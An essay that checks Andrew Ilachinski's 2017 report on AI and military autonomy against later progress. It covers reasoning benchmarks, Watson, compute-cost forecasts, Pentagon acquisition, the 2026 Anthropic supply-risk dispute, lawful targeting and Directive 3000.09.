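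The rule was a fair description of AI in 2016, and Ilachinski repeated it almost word for word in 2020, as it was ceasing to be useful. METR has since turned the idea behind the rule into a measurement. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It was about an hour for the best model of early 2025 and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

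The time a task takes is not the only thing that makes it hard, though. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success also depended on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, which makes them easier for AI than much ordinary work of the same length.

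### Reasoning and Watson

Ilachinski thought that reasoning was where AI lagged furthest behind people. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Deduction** draws a conclusion that must be true if the starting facts are. If all oranges are fruits and all fruits grow on trees, then all oranges grow on trees.
- **Induction** goes from particular observations to a general rule.
- **Abduction** goes from a set of clues to the explanation that best fits them, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis.

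He says that computers surpass people at deduction but are far behind at the other two. This is hard to reconcile with his remark a few lines later that every deep learning system is effectively an "inductive inference machine". He seems to mean that these systems did induction well in limited domains but badly in open-ended ones.

Abduction is hard because many explanations may fit the clues. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease that causes a fever in 90% of cases, and 10% of the other patients have a fever too. Among 1,000 patients, nine have both the disease and a fever, while 99 have a fever without the disease. A fever therefore raises the chance of the disease from 1% to only about 8%, so the doctor has to look for more evidence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that computers could never do abduction properly, because they follow local rules while the best explanation may depend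 on anything else one knows. Ilachinski sidesteps the objection by saying that the Pentagon doesn't need "true intelligence", only enough of it to carry out a mission.

Ilachinski's example of abductive reasoning was Watson, the IBM system that beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson generated many possible answers to a clue, gathered evidence for and against each, and combined the evidence into a confidence score. It pressed the buzzer only if the best score was high enough. Ilachinski liked that the method wasn't tied to one subject and that Watson, unlike AlphaGo, could show its alternatives and evidence. IBM was already adapting it to medical diagnosis, and he thought a similar system might help decide which documents to declassify.

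Ilachinski also described Watson's weaknesses. A core team of 20 had needed about four years to build it, and each new subject required new content, training questions and scoring methods. In the televised match, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", apparently because it gave little weight to the category. Cummings was more sceptical and wrote that people confused a machine finely tuned to search databases with one that has knowledge.

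Cummings was closer to the truth about Watson. By 2020, Ilachinski reported that most of IBM's nearly 50 medical partnerships had produced nothing they could sell. Watson's cancer product had reportedly recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments, and in a study of 656 colon cancer patients it agreed with experts only half the time. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022 and now uses the name "watsonx" for products built around language models.

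A later AI system did well at medical diagnosis, the kind of abduction at which Watson had failed after years of work by IBM. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on the language model o3 with 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. It was right about 80% of the time, while practising doctors averaged 20%, though the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books.

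AI has made similar progress in induction. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none, but in December 2024 a version of o3 solved 76%.

The clearest evidence against Ilachinski's verdict comes from mathematics. Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) that in November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. With a great deal of help from AI, they proved that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds without any outside force. A computer can check one version of the proof. A finished proof is pure deduction, at which Ilachinski thought computers already excelled.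 But finding one requires guessing which intermediate results might be true and which approach is worth pursuing, and that is much more like abduction.

Ilachinski, however, was mainly thinking of a military machine that meets a situation its training never covered and has to work out quickly what it is seeing. A proof is poor evidence of whether a machine can do this, because mathematics has fixed rules and does not involve combat.

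### Language models and the surveys of January 2017

Ilachinski included language in his list of hard problems, and called extracting meaning from ordinary text "arguably 'the' most difficult open-research problem" in language processing. He didn't suggest that training a model to predict text might solve this problem or help with reasoning. Google researchers released *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June 2017, about five months after Ilachinski completed the January report. The paper introduced the transformer, a network design in which each word's representation draws directly on those of other words in the passage. The transformer made much larger language models practical because the calculations for all the words can run at the same time in training. Ilachinski doesn't mention it in the October report's account of recent progress.

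That is easy to forgive, because the paper was about translation and OpenAI's first GPT model was still a year away. The sequel of October 2020 is harder to excuse. GPT-3 had appeared in May, but Ilachinski named no GPT model among his ten "hits" of 2017 to 2020, half of which were about games. He suggested that deep learning may have entered "an era of diminishing returns". Two years before ChatGPT came out, he also reprinted a list of conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, one of which is that the task doesn't require detailed, wide-ranging conversation with a person.

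Others made similar misjudgments in January 2017. Cummings ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, from skills and rules up to knowledge and expertise, and put the top two levels beyond computers "for now", which was fair at the time. But Cummings also wrote that data-driven programs "cannot generalize" and can consider only the variables their designers chose at the start, and called deep learning's advances evolutionary rather than revolutionary. JASON, like Ilachinski, counted Watson as a success.

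JASON also treated general AI as a separate pursuit, as Ilachinski did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, recent progress on specific tasks had brought no comparable advance towards general abilities. Under Ilachinski's definition, a program that predicts the next word is a narrow AI because it trains on a single task. But the text it has to predict includes medical notes, computer code and mathematical proofs, and a model that predicts all of these well has learned much more than one skill.

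## What it expected for computing, industry and the military

Ilachinski made few predictions about AI software itself. His own expectations were about the price of computing, who would develop AI, and how well the military could keep up. The other forecasts in the January report come from banks, government advisers and fellow researchers.

### Computing power and the brain

In his first tenet, Ilachinski predicted that computers would match the brain's 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 10 to 15 years, at an affordable price (about $1,000 on his chart). That five-year range has only just begun and ends around the start of 2032.

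Ilachinski does not say what kind of calculation he means, which now matters a great deal because AI chips can store each number in fewer bits. This makes the numbers coarser (a 4-bit number can take only 16 values) but lets the chip do more calculations a second, and language models still work surprisingly well. The table gives approximate peak speeds for Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024. It assumes a price of $35,000, the middle of the range Nvidia's chief executive gave at the time.

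| Bits per number | Calculations a second | Share of 10¹⁶ | Calculations a second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.8% | 2 × 10¹² |
| 16 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 22% | 6 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 45% | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 90% | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

At 4 bits, one chip almost reaches the target, but $1,000 buys only about a fortieth of it. Gaming graphics cards are better value. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, manages about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 4 bits, or about a twelfth of the target per $1,000. To close the gap by the start of 2032, the number of calculations a dollar buys would have to double about every two years. The research group Epoch AI found that this number doubled about every two and a half years for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the forecast would come true a couple of years late at 4 bits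 and much later at 16.

The estimate for the brain is far less certain. Beside his chart, Ilachinski gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and cites a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷. He also gives a lower estimate of 10¹⁴, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a long 2020 review, Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. If that is correct, about $1,200 worth of graphics card already provides enough computing power, and the forecast came true early.

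Ilachinski wrote that the precise value "does not matter" and that nothing magical happens at the threshold. He was right, because the abilities of language models depend on how much computation developers use to train them, and developers scaled up training before one brain's worth of computation became cheap. A machine doing 10¹⁶ calculations a second would do about 10²⁵ in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, by running thousands of chips at once.

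### Commercial research and military buying

In January, Ilachinski wrote that companies were now driving most of the key innovations in AI, and in October he added that they would probably continue to. He supported this with other people's forecasts for 2018, which put annual spending at $7.5 billion on military robots and $43 billion on commercial and industrial ones. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, held the same view. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) notes that American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014. However, Lau and Haugh (2018) write in *Megatrend Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that the Pentagon still paid for much of the basic research at universities, and that the Office of Naval Research had helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s. Companies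 led in turning such research into working products.

Ilachinski worried that the Pentagon could not buy those products fast enough. He reports that military programmes took an average of 91 months to get from the first study of the options to a usable system, and that "even" information technology programmes took 81. Either figure supports his concern, but the contrast between them is doubtful because his source for the longer one, the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Policies and Procedures for the Acquisition of Information Technology* (2009), is itself about information technology.

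A programme that began in January 2017 and took 91 months would have reached the field in August 2024. By then:

- OpenAI had gone from having no GPT model to GPT-4.
- DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins.
- ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users.
- Two DeepMind systems had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

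The military could move faster when it bought software outside the usual process. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video, and by December military units were using its first software. Large weapons programmes have slowed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2025 that major programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. The Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023 to speed up delivery, promised thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years, but press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds.

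By 2026 commercial AI was so far ahead that the Pentagon was trying to dictate terms to its suppliers rather than build its own leading models. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, but it refused. In March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute through the court's opinion.

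On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel order, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The September ruling stands for now, but Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still expected the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

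Ilachinski described the gap between companies and the Pentagon as one of speed and focus. He wrote that companies work on simpler problems, can leave the hard parts to people and seldom face an intelligent enemy. He also had some evidence of a different obstacle, that suppliers might refuse to do military work. In his chapter on autonomous weapons, he names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook among the signers of a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The first clash came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven and Google let the contract lapse.

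### The Defense Science Board's table

Ilachinski borrowed a table from the Defense Science Board's 2016 study to show what autonomous systems would be able to do, and roughly when. The Board sorted abilities into four groups (sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and working in teams) and marked each ability as available today, likely in the near term or possible in the long term, without giving dates. Ilachinski calls the table a "notional place-holder" for the questions planners would have to answer, so its mistakes are mainly the Board's. The Board finished gathering information in August 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a professional player. Five of the table's entries show how the predicted order held up.

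| Ability | The Board's estimate | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Near term | In everyday use |
| Agility and dexterity | Near term | Robots run and jump well, but their hands are still clumsy with unfamiliar objects |
| Provably correct emergent behaviour | Near term | Researchers can prove it only for small or simplified groups of machines |
| Scene understanding | Long term | Models describe photographs and video well, but make mistakes about position and number |
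| General-purpose, idea-based reasoning | Long term | Language models do it well in text and mathematics, less reliably in physical settings |

Two of the long-term abilities arrived before two of the near-term ones. The Board evidently expected general reasoning to be among the last things machines would learn. But the internet held an enormous supply of text and pictures for training, while nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel and do.

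The third entry is about groups of machines, such as swarms of drones, whose joint behaviour nobody has programmed directly. Ilachinski reprinted the table, though he had good reason to question the Board's optimism on this entry. Elsewhere in the January report he says that no general method connects the rules for individual robots to the behaviour of a swarm, and that unforeseen behaviour is "a virtual certainty" in sufficiently complex systems.

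### Telling lawful targets apart

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects. Ilachinski wrote that machines could already recognise tanks, artillery and simple objects in uncluttered surroundings, but that the reasoning needed for judgements in cluttered surroundings was "currently beyond reach".

The difficulty comes from the legal definition of a military objective. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank almost always qualifies, but a school might qualify while soldiers are firing from it and stop qualifying when they leave. A machine therefore has to recognise a school and also work out what people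 are using it for. Israel's Harpy, the only weapon in service that Ilachinski names as choosing its own targets, avoids most of this problem by searching for enemy radar signals and diving into their source.

Even recognition has proved harder than he suggested. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Maven was still useful because it can search far more pictures than people can. In February 2024, American forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and people made the decisions.

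In Ukraine, both sides have used AI mainly to get around jamming. A pilot judges that a target is lawful and selects it on a screen, and the drone then steers itself over the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had also attacked without human involvement, on a small scale, using software that recognised 64 types of Russian military equipment.

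Drones came to dominate much of the fighting in Ukraine, but most were cheap machines with human pilots rather than the adaptive swarms that take up much of Ilachinski's report.

Judging people is harder still. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of targets. Language models can now reason about context in a way no system could in 2017, and might eventually help. But in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the leading models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. No military has published evidence that a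 machine can make these judgements dependably in combat, so the limitation Ilachinski described as current in 2017 still holds.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

In the executive summary, Ilachinski writes that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, "expressly prohibits" lethal weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He repeats this on page 210, but on page 212 he says that developing such weapons is "not strictly forbidden".

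The later statement is correct. The directive exempts some kinds of weapon from special approval, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any weapon outside the exempt kinds before development and again before it entered service. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, with some changes to who gives approval, and still required a review rather than imposing a ban. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets.

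Anyone who relied on Ilachinski's executive summary would therefore misunderstand the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

### Forecasts from other people

Ilachinski reports that Bank of America Merrill Lynch expected the AI market to grow from $2 billion in 2015 to $36 billion in 2020 and $127 billion in 2025, or about 51% a year. Lau and Haugh quote the same bank as expecting $70 billion in 2020, nearly twice as much, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on what is counted. The forecast for 2025 was much too low if chips are included, since Nvidia alone sold more than $190 billion worth of data-centre products in the year to January 2026, mostly for AI. If only sales of AI models and software are counted, the forecast may have been too high, since OpenAI took in only about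 $13 billion in 2025.

The bank's other forecast, that machines would do 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from about 10%, was almost certainly wrong. Nobody measures that share directly, but the International Federation of Robotics counted 74 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016 and 162 in 2023. If the share of tasks had risen in proportion, it would have reached about 22% by 2023. When Ilachinski chose this forecast, a more cautious one was available from the Boston Consulting Group, which expected 25% by 2025.

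He also gives 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, citing what he calls a survey of experts at the 2012 Singularity Summit. But the paper he cites, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analyses 95 dated predictions published since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala put little trust in them. They found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and that over a third of all the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Ilachinski reports 2040 as one view among many and doesn't endorse it.

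Many forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, the same year as in Ilachinski's footnote, although full automation is a stricter test than human-level ability.
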